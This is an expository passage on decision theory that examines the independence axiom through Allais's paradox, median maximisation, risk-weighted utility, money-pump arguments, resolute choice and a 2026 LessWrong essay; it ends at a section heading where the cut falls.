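Mongin also shows that Allais was disputing expected utility theory as an account of rational behaviour, not trying to prove that people break the axiom. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Samuelson and Savage had already conceded that the theory described real behaviour poorly, and they defended it as an account of rational behaviour. In a conversation around the time of the conference, Allais gave Savage one or more choice problems, and Savage's answers violated the theory. Savage later set out the paradox as a table of tickets,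 decided that one of his preferences had been a mistake, and changed it.

Allais gave two reasons for thinking the pattern rational. First, a very prudent person may put special weight on certainty, which is available only in the first choice. Second, the chances within a lottery may complement one another, so that the value of an 11% chance of a million depends on whether the other 89% brings a million or nothing.

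His own definition of rationality required a person to have a consistent ordering, use objective probabilities where they exist, and never prefer a lottery that gives a lower chance of reaching every level of payoff. A median maximiser meets the first two conditions and, as *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* notes, a weak form of the third. But the paradox does little to support the median rule, because a median maximiser is indifferent in both choices. Both options have a median of $1 million in the first choice and $0 in the second. Manski's dictionary method can break these ties in a way that produces Allais's pattern, for example by comparing the 0.005-quantiles and then, if those are equal, the 0.95-quantiles. In the first choice, the 0.005-quantile is higher for the sure million. In the second, it is $0 for both options, but the 0.95-quantile is higher for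 the riskier one.

One way to keep independence and still accept the pattern is to deny that the 10% chance of $5 million and 1% chance of nothing are equivalent to an 11% chance of a further lottery. Applying the axiom requires us to treat them as equivalent. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that we could recast the dispute between Allais and Savage as one about transitivity and the principle that only the final probabilities matter. Experiments can't settle which assumption to give up. Mongin reports that most theorists blame independence, partly because that makes it easier to build alternative theories. A median maximiser can't deny the equivalence, because they look only at the final probabilities.

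### Whether the other branch should matter

The direct argument for independence is that only one branch of a lottery will happen. In the example with bet 1, there is a one-third chance that the agent loses $5 whatever it chooses. Otherwise, it faces a choice between bet 1 and nothing, and it prefers bet 1. It would not rather have chosen nothing in either case, so it seems strange for it to choose nothing overall.

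Samuelson argued that the alternative prizes in a gamble can't complement each other. Bread and butter are complements because people eat them together. But someone who tosses a coin to decide between two prizes never gets both, so one prize can't make the other more or less valuable.

The reply is that a single person bears the whole risk, and that some things worth caring about are properties of the whole lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this attitude global sensitivity and illustrates it with two coffee drinkers. Both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting at least one. Expected utility theory has to describe both with the same kind of curved utility function, although their reasons differ.

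A guaranteed minimum and a limit on the chance of loss both depend on all the branches together. A bank that wants at most a 5% chance of losing money can accept a 4% risk in one branch only if its overall chance of loss stays within 5%. The direct argument assumes that a lottery's value comes from valuing its branches separately, which such a bank denies. The reply is therefore coherent, but anyone who gives it still has to explain why the limit matters more than the outcomes themselves.

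In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either child outright, because the coin is fair. This breaks independence, since she likes the coin toss, which is a mixture, better than both of its components. It also breaks betweenness, so a median maximiser who cared only about which child got the treat couldn't share her preference.

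The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that the mother isn't violating expected utility theory, because our description of the outcomes left out fairness. "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ben gets the treat because his mother chose him", and she can value it more. Similarly, winning nothing after turning down a sure million may bring frustration that winning nothing in Allais's second choice does not. Even someone who will die before the draw, and so can't feel frustrated, might care about having taken an avoidable risk.

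These descriptions are often more accurate, but if an outcome can include anything a person cares about, we can make any pattern of choices fit the theory. The descriptions also undermine von Neumann and Morgenstern's way of measuring utility. To measure how much the mother values giving the treat to Ben without a lottery, we would have to offer her lotteries with that outcome as a prize, which is a contradiction. So the defender of independence can account for fairness and regret, but only by weakening the theorem that made the axiom important.

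Expected utility theory also has difficulty accounting for caution about small bets. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if an expected-utility maximiser would always turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they were, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount at all. The first refusal seems sensible and the second absurd. The median does no better, because with ties settled downwards, a median maximiser turns down every even-chance bet that could lose money, however large the prize. If the chance of winning rises to 51%, they accept the bet however large the loss.

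### Theories that relax the axiom

Someone persuaded by Allais therefore doesn't have to adopt the median. Theories that keep betweenness let the straight lines of equal preference fan out or in. John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility (1982) and Lara Buchak's later generalisation, risk-weighted utility, instead change the weight given to better and worse results. They keep a restricted form of independence that applies only when the options rank events in the same order from worst to best.

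To find a lottery's risk-weighted utility, we start with the utility of its worst outcome and add the gain from each step up to a better one. We multiply each gain by r(q), where q is the chance of doing at least that well. The function r starts at r(0) = 0, never falls, and ends at r(1) = 1. If r(q) = q, the result is expected utility. If r(q) = q², the person gives less weight to gains they are unlikely to get.

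Suppose that $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and that r(q) = q². In Allais's first choice, the sure $1 million scores 1 and the riskier option scores 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. In the second choice, the safer option scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and the riskier option scores 2 × 0.10² = 0.02. These scores give the pattern Allais defended without redescribing any outcome.

The median fits the same formula if r(q) is 0 up to one half and 1 above it. A gain then counts in full if the person has a better than even chance of getting it, and otherwise counts for nothing. The sudden jump in r causes many of the median's oddities, and a smooth r avoids them. With r(q) = q² and utility proportional to money, the family with a 1% risk of losing their $300,000 house would pay up to $5,970 for full insurance, about twice their expected loss.

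## The money-pump argument for independence

A smooth r removes the median rule's sudden jumps, but risk-weighted utility still violates the independence axiom. Defenders of the axiom argue that anyone who violates it could end up paying for something they could have kept for free. This argument adapts the money pump, which is easiest to understand when used against cyclic preferences.

### The pump against a cycle

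Suppose someone chooses between gambles by the median difference, so they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They hold Gamble A. A trader lets them exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, for a fee of 0.1 each time. Each exchange has a median gain of 1 before the fee, so they accept all three. They end up with Gamble A again and are 0.3 poorer.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) illustrates the pump with an academic in 1955 who prefers the higher rank when two salaries are $500 apart and the higher salary when they are $1,000 apart. A dean moves the academic from a full professorship at $5,000 to an assistant professorship at $6,000, then to an associate professorship at $5,500, and then back to the full professorship. The dean collects $20 at each step.

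Someone who knows all the offers in advance can avoid the money pump by reasoning backwards. If they held B, they would pay to exchange it for A, so taking B means ending up with A and paying three fees. They would rather keep C, so they exchange A for C and stop, having paid one fee for a gamble they prefer to A.

But another pump, which Gustafsson developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz, works on people who plan ahead. The person holds Gamble A, and the trader offers to go away for a fee of 0.1. If they refuse, the trader will offer B for A, and if they refuse that too, C for A. They would accept C, because they prefer it to A. Refusing B therefore means getting C, and they prefer B to C, so they would accept B. This means that refusing to pay the fee leads to B, and they prefer A minus the fee to B. So they pay to keep a gamble they could have kept for free by turning down every offer. With more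 rounds of offers, the payment can exceed $1 million, as long as small fees don't change their preferences.

Backward induction is controversial when it requires people to assume they would choose rationally at points they could reach only by choosing irrationally. This money pump avoids that problem because it ends as soon as the person pays.

All these pumps need a strict preference at every step. As Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, they don't work on someone who is indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z but prefers X to Z, as people can be when they treat medians as intervals. In 2010 Gustafsson tried to close this gap by spreading the three options over three events to create a strict cycle. Mongin replies that this method can fail if a person's preferences depend on which event occurs. His example is a climber who cares which mountain they climb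 only if they turn out to be moderately fit.

### A pump that works through time

Someone who ranks gambles by their medians has no preference cycle to exploit. They pay for an exchange only if it raises the median of what they hold, so a series of exchanges can't return them to the gamble they started with.

To exploit this agent, a trader has to wait for the medians to change, which can happen when part of a lottery's risk resolves. Suppose the agent has a one-third chance of losing $5 and otherwise gets bet 1. The median outcome is −$5. The trader offers to replace bet 1 with nothing for 10 cents. This raises the median to −10 cents, so the agent accepts, and would have paid almost $5. Everyone then learns whether the $5 loss has happened. If it hasn't, the agent holds nothing, and the trader offers bet 1 back for another 10 cents. Bet 1 has a median of +$1, so the agent accepts again.

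| | If the $5 loss strikes (1/3) | If it does not (2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| No trades | −$5 | Bet 1 |
| After the first swap | −$5.10 | −$0.10 |
| After both swaps | −$5.10 | Bet 1, minus 20 cents |

The agent ends up with what it would have had without trading, minus 10 cents if the loss occurs and 20 cents if it doesn't.

In *Money pumping*, Armstrong (2009) calls this a weak money pump. A strong pump returns people to their exact starting holdings before any lottery comes due, so the trader can start again immediately. A weak pump leaves them where they would have been without trading, but some of the risk has resolved by then, so the trader needs a new lottery each time. Armstrong proved that people with complete and continuous preferences are immune to strong pumps exactly when those preferences are transitive. If the preferences are transitive, people are immune to weak pumps exactly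 when the preferences also satisfy independence.

His proof uses a slightly different form of independence: any exchange that improves a lottery must improve at least one of its branches. If this holds, then after every exchange and every draw, some possible outcome leaves the agent better off than if they hadn't traded, so a trader can't be certain of bringing them back to where they would have been. If it doesn't hold, the trader can sell the agent an exchange that improves the lottery as a whole, then reverse it once the draw shows which branch the agent is on. The first swap in the die-bet example is such an exchange, since it raises the median of the whole lottery but leaves one branch at −$5 and replaces bet 1 with something the agent likes less. This half of the proof doesn't need continuity, so it applies to the median.

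Armstrong adds that people who violate independence can anticipate such trades and adjust. His theorem therefore describes what can happen to people who consider each offer without anticipating later ones.

### Whether it matters where the agent starts

Economists had long claimed that people who violate independence could be made to bet against themselves, but apparently no one had written down a proof. Green (1987), in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, found that the truth of this claim depends on whether people start with a lottery or a sure amount.

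For anyone who violates independence, there is some initial lottery from which a trader who can observe how it turns out can lead them to a result that is never better and sometimes worse. The die-bet pump is an example, since its agent already faces a possible loss at the start.

Green's construction works on people who start with a sure amount only if they sometimes prefer a mixture of two lotteries to both of its components. Suppose someone would rather toss a coin between X and Y than have either outright. The trader sells them the toss for a sure amount that they find just as good. After the coin lands, the trader buys back whichever lottery they got, again for a sure amount that they find just as good. Both possible buy-back prices are lower than what they paid, so they lose money however the coin lands.

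This construction doesn't work against a median maximiser, who never prefers the toss to both X and Y because the median satisfies a weak form of betweenness. Green showed that such people are safe when they start with a sure amount, but the result assumes that they always value an improvement. A median maximiser doesn't always do so, and might exchange a sure $3 for a gamble that has the same median but sometimes pays only $1.

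If the agent accepts only exchanges that raise its median, it will always have some chance of ending up with more than it started with, but this gives it little protection. Suppose an agent with no bets is offered one cent to take on a one-third chance of losing $5. This raises its median from 0 to 1 cent, so it accepts. If it doesn't lose the $5, it also accepts bet 1. Together, the two decisions give it a 5/9 chance of losing $4.99 and a 4/9 chance of winning $1.01. The median is −$4.99, so it would have refused the combination as a package.

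### Hammond's theorem

In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond gave a more general argument that covers people who plan ahead. One version has three premises.

*Forward-looking choice* requires a person to base each choice only on what can still happen. *Dynamic consistency* requires them to keep to the plan they judged best at the start. The last premise is that chances resolved in stages are equivalent to the same overall chances resolved all at once.

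Suppose an agent prefers bet 1 to nothing. It faces a one-third chance of losing $5, and if it escapes the loss, it will choose between bet 1 and nothing. The loss can no longer happen at that point, so forward-looking choice implies that the agent takes bet 1. Dynamic consistency then implies that taking bet 1 was also the plan it judged best at the start. Given the premise about stages, the agent must therefore prefer a gamble with a two-thirds chance of bet 1 and a one-third chance of losing $5 to the same gamble with nothing in place of bet 1. The same reasoning applies to any X, Y and Z and any probability p, so the agent must satisfy independence.

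Etchart-Vincent (2002) states the result as an equivalence in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*. If people have complete, transitive and continuous preferences, choose by looking forward, and treat staged chances as equal to one-stage chances, they are dynamically consistent if and only if their preferences satisfy independence.

Hammond himself assumed less about preferences and more about behaviour. A forum post with the same title as his paper, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, sets out his premises in a summary that he has endorsed. He considers a rule that selects at least one acceptable option at every choice point of every possible decision tree. The rule must select the same options in the rest of a tree as it would if the rest were the whole problem. And if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour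 must lead to the same consequences in both. (Hammond called this last requirement "consequentialism", a term Etchart-Vincent uses for forward-looking choice.) Continuity is needed only to get from these premises to expected utility, so the median's violation of continuity doesn't exempt it from the theorem. Hammond's later version, published in 2022, again derives completeness and transitivity as well as independence.

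A median maximiser therefore has to reject at least one premise. Someone who took medians stage by stage would reject the premise about stages. The rule discussed here looks only at final probabilities, so it satisfies that premise, and anyone who follows it has to reject forward-looking choice or dynamic consistency.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Etchart-Vincent retells Hammond's example of someone who would most like to drink for a while and then stop, but won't want to stop once they have started. A *naive* chooser ignores this change of preference, starts drinking and becomes an addict. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts it and never starts. A *resolute* chooser drinks for a while and then stops as planned. The naive and sophisticated choosers give up dynamic consistency, because neither carries out the plan that looked best at the start. The resolute chooser gives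 up forward-looking choice.

In the die-bet pump, the naive median maximiser loses 10 or 20 cents even if it knows about both offers from the start. The best plan is to make the first swap and refuse the second. The agent adopts this plan and makes the first swap, but then it prefers bet 1 to nothing.

The sophisticated median maximiser predicts that it would buy bet 1 back, so making the first swap would give it a 5/9 chance of losing at least $5.10. It therefore refuses the swap and keeps its original lottery, which has a median of −$5, and loses nothing to the trader. But if the trader withdrew the later offer, the agent could make the first swap and have a median of −$0.10. It would therefore pay up to $4.90 to have the later offer withdrawn, even though it could refuse that offer when it came.

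Etchart-Vincent lists aversion to free information among the possible harms of violating independence, and the sophisticated agent shows this aversion too. Suppose it faces the same one-third chance of losing $5 and must choose between bet 1 and nothing before it learns whether it will lose the $5. It chooses nothing, which gives it a median of 0. If someone offered to tell it about the loss before it chose, it would pay almost $5 not to know, because it would take bet 1 if it learned that it was safe.

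The resolute median maximiser makes the first swap and refuses the second. It pays 10 cents for a lottery that it preferred to its original one by nearly $5, so nobody has exploited it. Etchart-Vincent thinks resolute choice is a better standard of rationality than sophisticated choice but harder for real people to carry out.

### Making the sophisticated chooser pay

Gustafsson's money pump for independence exploits a sophisticated agent's willingness to pay to have an offer withdrawn. Suppose the agent has a one-third chance of losing $5 and otherwise gets nothing, so its median is 0. A trader announces a plan to offer the agent bet 1 for free if the loss doesn't occur, but will drop the plan for a payment now. The agent knows that it would accept bet 1 and that this would lower its overall median to −$5, so it pays, say, $4.90 to prevent the offer.

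| | If the $5 loss strikes (1/3) | If it does not (2/3) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay now | −$9.90 | −$4.90 | −$4.90 |
| Don't pay, then accept bet 1 | −$5 | Bet 1 | −$5 |
| Don't pay, then refuse bet 1 | −$5 | $0 | $0 |

In every case, the agent ends up $4.90 worse off than if it had refused both offers. As in the pump against planners with cyclic preferences, the offers stop once the agent pays, so it needs to trust its own judgement only at points it could reach by choosing sensibly.

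Besides forward-looking choice, Gustafsson assumes that people who prefer one thing to another would pay some small amount for it. (Median maximisers would, because a fee lowers the median by exactly the fee.) He also assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for free, and that whether someone's preferences are rational doesn't depend on luck, so it is no defence that such traders are rare. Gustafsson accepts that paying is sensible for someone with these preferences, but he criticises the preferences themselves.

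The philosopher Johanna Thoma objects that such arguments can judge an agent by two standards. One is to do as well as possible at each moment with the options that remain. By that standard, the agent is right to pay and has nothing to regret. The other is to do as well as possible with the options open at the start. By that standard, the agent should refuse bet 1 later, and then it has no reason to pay. Gustafsson replies that the two standards never conflict for agents who maximise expected utility, so a conflict reveals a fault in the agent's preferences. This shows an advantage of expected utility. But someone who accepts both standards, and treats staged chances as equal to one-stage chances, has already accepted the premises of Hammond's theorem, and someone who doubts independence will also doubt one of the standards.

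Another possible defence is a policy that Gustafsson calls self-regulation and attributes to Arif Ahmed. People who follow it avoid, if they can, any choice that might lead to a result they would not have picked from the full list of possible results. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden made a similar suggestion in 2001, arguing that behaviour can break the standard axioms without being vulnerable to money pumps. Someone with cyclic preferences among Gambles A, B and C could use this policy against the trader who charges a fee to go away. They would never pick A minus a fee from a list that included A, so they refuse to pay, and later accept B. Gustafsson objects that they prefer A minus the fee to B, so they have done worse by their own preferences. Ahmed answers that they have still avoided exploitation. That is a good answer to the complaint that cyclic preferences cost money, but Gustafsson's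 complaint is that they are irrational.

Self-regulation also has limits. Suppose the person has an equal chance of getting A, B or C. After the draw, the trader will offer to exchange A for C, B for A, or C for B, for two fees. The person would accept any of these offers, so they expect to end up with the same chances of A, B and C, minus two fees. They would do better to pay one fee at the start to prevent the exchange. The policy doesn't rule out paying, because they would not have picked either result, losing one fee or losing two, from the full list.

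The policy doesn't help the median maximiser, for the same reason. The agent would not have picked a payment of $4.90 from the full list, but if it refuses to pay, it will go on to accept bet 1, which it would not have picked either. Both choices break the policy, and the agent prefers to pay. So Cubitt and Sugden's point doesn't protect a median maximiser that chooses by looking forward.

### The argument against Allais's pattern

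The money pump for independence works only on someone who prefers X to Y but prefers a mixture of Y and Z to the same mixture of X and Z. People with Allais's pattern of choices need not have such preferences, because they may be indifferent between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million when these are the only prospects.

In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) defends a restricted form of independence. If two lotteries share a part, making the same replacement for that part in both should not reverse someone's preference between them. Allais's pattern of preferences violates this condition because his two choices differ only in what tickets 12–100 pay.

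Suppose a coin toss decides which of Allais's choices a person faces, and they would pay $1,000 for their preferred option in either. On heads they pay for the sure million, and on tails for the riskier option. Before the toss, this gives them a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, minus $1,000 in every case. Taking the other option each time would give them exactly the same chances without the fee. In his 2022 book, Gustafsson turns this into a money pump by adding an opening offer, which the person accepts to avoid the larger cost of their own later choices.

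This argument assumes only that a lottery becomes worse if every outcome becomes worse and the probabilities stay the same. Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's pattern, accepts a stronger principle. The argument doesn't require people to be neutral about risk.

A median maximiser is indifferent in both of Allais's choices, but the argument works against them with different lotteries. They prefer Gamble B to Gamble A when each carries a one-third chance of getting 0 instead, but prefer A to B when each carries a one-third chance of getting 10 instead. If a coin toss decides which of these choices they face, they will pay to get the gamble they prefer in each case, although taking the other gamble each time would give them the same overall chances for free.

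Neither the pump nor the coin-toss argument proves the full independence axiom. Gustafsson shows this with a deliberately implausible theory in which every outcome is good, neutral or cancelling. A lottery's score is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or 0 if the difference is negative. The theory satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity. Mixing both lotteries with a third never reverses a preference between them, but it can turn the preference into indifference. For example, a good outcome scores higher than a neutral one, but if each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures score 0.

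To rule out such cases, Gustafsson also assumes completeness, transitivity and the stronger principle that a lottery improves whenever one of its possible outcomes improves. The median rule violates this principle because it produces the ties that troubled Manski. A median maximiser can therefore reject this part of the argument, but doing so makes little difference, because they reverse preferences outright and the money pump against reversals doesn't use the stronger principle.

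### The case against resolute choice

Resolute choosers escape all of these pumps. In Gustafsson's pump, a resolute median maximiser refuses to pay, refuses bet 1 when it is offered, and so keeps its lottery. Gustafsson argues that resolute choice isn't a rational way to avoid the pump. He distinguishes six things the term might mean and rejects each as a defence.

The agent might change its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it no longer wants bet 1. Gustafsson says this supports his argument, because the agent has had to give up the preferences he was criticising. Alternatively, the agent might make itself unable to deviate from the plan, like Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. But the original problem didn't include a way for the agent to bind itself, and if we add one, we can also make it too expensive to be worth using.

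Some defenders say that the agent still prefers bet 1 but has a higher-order preference for keeping to its plans. Gustafsson replies that the agent's overall preferences should already include anything it cares about. We could include plan-keeping by describing the outcomes more fully, so that "nothing, having kept to the plan" differs from "bet 1, having broken it". He thinks it irrational to care about this difference for its own sake, because once the agent has escaped the loss, the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply. He compares this to worrying about sunk costs, which one can no longer recover.

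Gustafsson acknowledges that he departs from the purely formal approach to decision theory, which doesn't restrict what people may care about. He thinks some restriction is necessary, because otherwise people could excuse any series of choices by describing the outcomes more fully. That is a fair point against resolute choosers who rely on fuller descriptions, but defenders of independence also use them to explain why the mother with one treat prefers to toss a coin. Gustafsson accepts the mother's case because he thinks fairness is worth caring about and loyalty to an old plan isn't. So the argument depends on a judgement about values, which the axioms can't settle.

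A more modest kind of resolute chooser keeps to a plan only if they don't prefer to abandon it. This may help people who can't compare the options they face later, but it doesn't help the median maximiser, who strictly prefers bet 1 to nothing.

The remaining possibility is that the agent refuses bet 1 even though it prefers it. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that this can be rational because following the plan gives the agent a better prospect than it would have had without the plan. Gustafsson, drawing on Michael Bratman, replies that going without the plan is no longer an option. The agent is now choosing between bet 1 and nothing, and if it prefers bet 1 all things considered, it has no reason to refuse.

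This reply is convincing if the agent's preference between bet 1 and nothing, considered on their own, determines what it should do once the loss has been ruled out. Gustafsson assumes that it does, because he holds that only the part of a decision tree the agent can still reach should matter. Resolute choosers reject this forward-looking premise, which is also a premise of Hammond's theorem. They can say that they rank whole plans, and that the plan of accepting bet 1 was always worse. But they still have to explain why a $5 loss that can no longer happen should stop them from taking a bet they would otherwise want.

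## Violating independence without being exploited

A resolute chooser has to explain why a loss that can no longer happen should affect what they do next. The economist Mark Machina offered an explanation in 1989, using the example of the mother with one treat and two children. She tosses a coin and her daughter wins. Her son points out that she can either give his sister the treat or toss again, and that she has always preferred a toss to giving it outright to either child. His mother replies that he has already had his chance. If only the options still open mattered, her son would be right, and he could repeat the argument after every toss he lost.

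Her preferences now depend on the toss that has already happened, much as what someone wants for dinner can depend on what they had for lunch, so she isn't forcing herself to keep to a plan.

### Risks that came to nothing

On Machina's view, someone who has escaped a risk should rank the remaining options by putting each one back into the original lottery and comparing the resulting lotteries. For the median maximiser that has escaped a one-third chance of losing $5, the original lottery had a median of −$5 with bet 1 and $0 with no bet. So it still prefers no bet, and a trader can't sell it bet 1 or charge it for withdrawing the offer.

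The philosopher Edward McClennen reached the same behaviour in a different way, through the theory of resolute choice he developed in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. Gustafsson objected that resolute choosers must either act against their preferences or change them. Machina's chooser does neither, because its preference for nothing never goes away. Gustafsson could still call this preference strange, but that objection concerns what the agent values, and the agent hasn't lost any money.

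In the die-bet pump, resolute choice also gave the agent a median nearly $5 higher than sophisticated choice did. A resolute agent doesn't pay to avoid information, since it can always receive the information and still follow its plan.

The drawback is that the agent's choices depend on its history. Two median maximisers with the same wealth can respond differently to bet 1. If one escaped a one-third chance of losing $5 last week and the other never faced it, the first declines and the second accepts, although the bet will have the same effect on both. The first agent has to remember the risks it has survived, and someone has to decide how far back the record should go, because the same agent would have taken the bet if it had started planning a minute after its escape.

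### The 2026 essay

*On The Independence Axiom* (Kendiukhov, 2026), posted on LessWrong in March, revived the case for resolute choice. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from his other postulates before they found consistent geometries without it. It mainly argues that Hammond's theorem requires forward-looking choice as well as dynamic consistency, so resolute choosers can violate independence without being exploited by a money pump.

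That much is correct, though the essay first said that sophisticated choosers are safe too, until the philosopher Elliott Thornley prompted a correction. One commenter still found the position odd, because anyone who drops forward-looking choice sometimes takes an option they like less than another available one. Doing so loses them money, which was the reason for worrying about money pumps.

The two losses are different, though. A pumped agent ends up worse off than if it had refused every trade, however the dice fall. A resolute agent that refuses bet 1 forgoes $1 on four rolls out of six but saves $5 on the other two, so its choice is not a mistake if the test is whether it loses money for certain.

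Kendiukhov also argues that independence is unreasonable in itself. Suppose someone must choose between a sure gain of $5,000 and an even chance of doubling or halving their wealth, but has only a 10% chance of getting the option they choose. Kendiukhov says that if they would otherwise get $1 million, they have a safety net and can take the riskier option, but if they would otherwise get nothing, they should choose the $5,000.

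One commenter replied that the safety net doesn't cover the bad outcome. Whatever the other 90% brings, the riskier option carries a 5% chance of halving the person's wealth, and in that case they don't get the million. Another noticed that the essay uses the safety-net argument to defend Allais's pattern, which runs the opposite way. People play safe when the shared branch pays $1 million and take the risk when it pays nothing. A median maximiser follows the safety-net advice, choosing boldly among Gambles A, B and C when the alternative is a windfall and cautiously when it is a disaster. So "looking at the whole lottery" can support opposite patterns of choice and doesn't settle which to adopt.

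### Is maximising growth a form of resolute choice?

The essay's main example of a resolute chooser comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. Its followers judge a series of bets by how fast one person's wealth would grow over time, rather than by the average across many imagined people.

Suppose a fair coin multiplies a player's stake by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. A player who stakes everything on every toss raises their mean wealth by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail together multiply their wealth by 0.9, so they lose money if they get equal numbers of each. After ten tosses, their mean wealth is 1.63 times their starting wealth, and their median wealth is 0.59 times their starting wealth.

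A player's wealth grows fastest if they stake a quarter of it on each toss. A head and a tail together then multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9, or 1.0125. Gamblers call this way of setting stakes the Kelly criterion. Among plans that stake the same fraction on every toss, staking a quarter also gives the highest median wealth after ten tosses.

Kendiukhov argues that such a player is resolute, because they evaluate the whole series of bets at once and then stick to their strategy. The player also seems to violate independence, because the quantity they average depends on the process they are in. They average the logarithm of wealth when gains compound, and wealth itself when gains add up.

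Several commenters rejected this step. One pointed out that people who maximise expected utility stick to their plans too. Resolute choice means sticking to a plan even when one would choose differently after looking afresh at the remaining options. That conflict never arises in the coin game, because after any run of heads and tails the best stake is still a quarter of the player's current money.

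Another commenter argued that the player is maximising the expected logarithm of final wealth, which satisfies independence by construction. Kendiukhov answered that the growth theory's rule and logarithmic utility differ when gains are added to wealth instead of multiplying it. For example, suppose a person with $100 is offered an even chance of winning $60 or losing $50. They should accept under the growth theory's rule for additive bets, since the bet gains $5 on average, but decline under logarithmic utility, since an even chance of ending with $160 or $50 is worth only about $89 to them. The commenter replied that the two rules nearly agree for bets that are small relative to a person's wealth, and that the logarithm is the better guide to growth for large ones. Two losses in a row on this bet would leave the person with nothing.

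The growth theory also has trouble comparing an additive bet with a compounding one. No single transformation suits both, so Kendiukhov uses a different one for each. But then one score is in dollars and the other in logarithms of dollars, and the theory needs another rule for ranking them. So when the growth theory gives clear advice in the coin game, following it amounts to maximizing expected utility. Nobody in the discussion showed that people who follow the theory where it departs from expected utility would be safe from a money pump. The logical point about Hammond's theorem still holds because it doesn't depend on this example.

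The essay also draws on updateless decision theory, a proposal developed on LessWrong. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best in advance and follows it whatever it later observes. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who worked on these ideas, wrote in 2022 that every argument for utility functions he knew of assumes that people stop caring about the possible worlds an observation rules out. But as a commenter replied, an updateless agent can still choose among policies by expected utility. So the fact that an agent can violate independence without being exploited, once it gives up forward-looking choice, is not a reason to violate it.

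### One policy for a whole life

Armstrong's 2015 proposal removes the question of when a resolute chooser should start planning. The agent lists every policy it could follow for the rest of its life, works out the median result of each, and picks the policy with the best median. He calls this an "ultra-choice" and says that independence doesn't apply to it because the agent chooses only once.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about single choices, so its axioms also apply to the choice of a policy. Each policy gives the agent a lottery over whole lives, and a median maximiser's ranking of those lotteries violates independence just as its ranking of small gambles does. A trader can't profit from the violation because the agent chooses only once. This answers the money-pump argument, but it won't persuade someone who accepts independence for other reasons.

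Benja Fallenstein's 2012 defence of independence, which Kendiukhov describes, concerns this situation. She imagined a perfect reasoner choosing a complete plan on someone's behalf. She argued that if one result of an experiment would make an action more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive, the action should look more attractive even before the result is known. The median maximiser facing a possible $5 loss breaks this rule, because it would rather have nothing than bet 1 until it learns that it is safe from the loss.

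### Seat belts

Choosing by the median works terribly for rare dangers if each precaution is considered separately. Armstrong's example is the seat belt. Suppose each trip without one carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death that the belt would have prevented, and a person will make 40,000 trips. If they never buckle up, their chance of dying this way is 33%. Because this is below 50%, the median result is survival with or without the belt, so a person who chooses by the median won't bother to wear one.

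But they face many other dangers, such as crossing roads without looking, smoking and standing near the edges of tall buildings. Suppose there are 200,000 such occasions in a lifetime, each with the same 1 in 100,000 risk of death and an equally trivial precaution. A person who took no precautions would have an 86% chance of dying from one of them. To keep that chance below 50%, they can skip about 69,000 precautions and must take the other 131,000. With a million occasions they could still skip only 69,000, so they would take 93% of the precautions.

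This looks almost like maximising expected utility, but the result is far worse, because the person still accepts nearly a 50% chance of death. Armstrong reduces that chance by adding injuries to the example. Suppose each skipped precaution also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a minor injury, and the person would rather take every precaution than be injured. They can then skip only 692 precautions before an injury becomes more likely than not, and the chance that one of those 692 kills them is 0.7%. Limiting the risk of injury also limits the risk of death, but only because the same precautions prevent both.

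The person also has to be resolute. The median is the same whichever 69,000 precautions they skip, so they may as well skip the first ones and be careful later. If they survive and then plan afresh, the new calculation allows them to skip the next 69,000 too. Someone who keeps planning afresh never takes any precautions, and so faces the 86% chance of death that they rejected at the start. To avoid this, they must count the risks they have already survived, as Machina's chooser does.

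### Why medians approach means

The seat-belt example rests on the general fact that a lottery's median and mean differ by at most one standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The gap between them can't exceed the outcomes' average distance from the median. That distance is no larger than their average distance from the mean, because the median minimizes the average distance to the outcomes. And the average distance from the mean is never more than the standard deviation.

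As someone takes more independent bets of the same kind, the mean total grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. A hundred bets have a hundred times the mean of one bet and ten times its standard deviation. The gap between median and mean therefore becomes small compared with the mean. This already happens with Bet 1 after a few rolls.

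| Copies of bet 1, each on its own roll | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$1 | −$1 | $2.83 |
| 2 | −$4 | −$2 | $4.00 |
| 3 | −$3 | −$3 | $4.90 |
| 10 | −$8 | −$10 | $8.94 |
| 100 | −$98 | −$100 | $28.28 |

A median maximiser who had to accept or refuse all the copies together would accept one but refuse two or more. The best feature of the whole-life proposal is that an agent following it still ignores Pascal's mugger, who promises a single remote chance, but makes the usual choices about ordinary repeated risks. Armstrong adds that the agent would start paying muggers if it expected to meet enough independent ones, which he thinks is right.

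### Where the convergence fails

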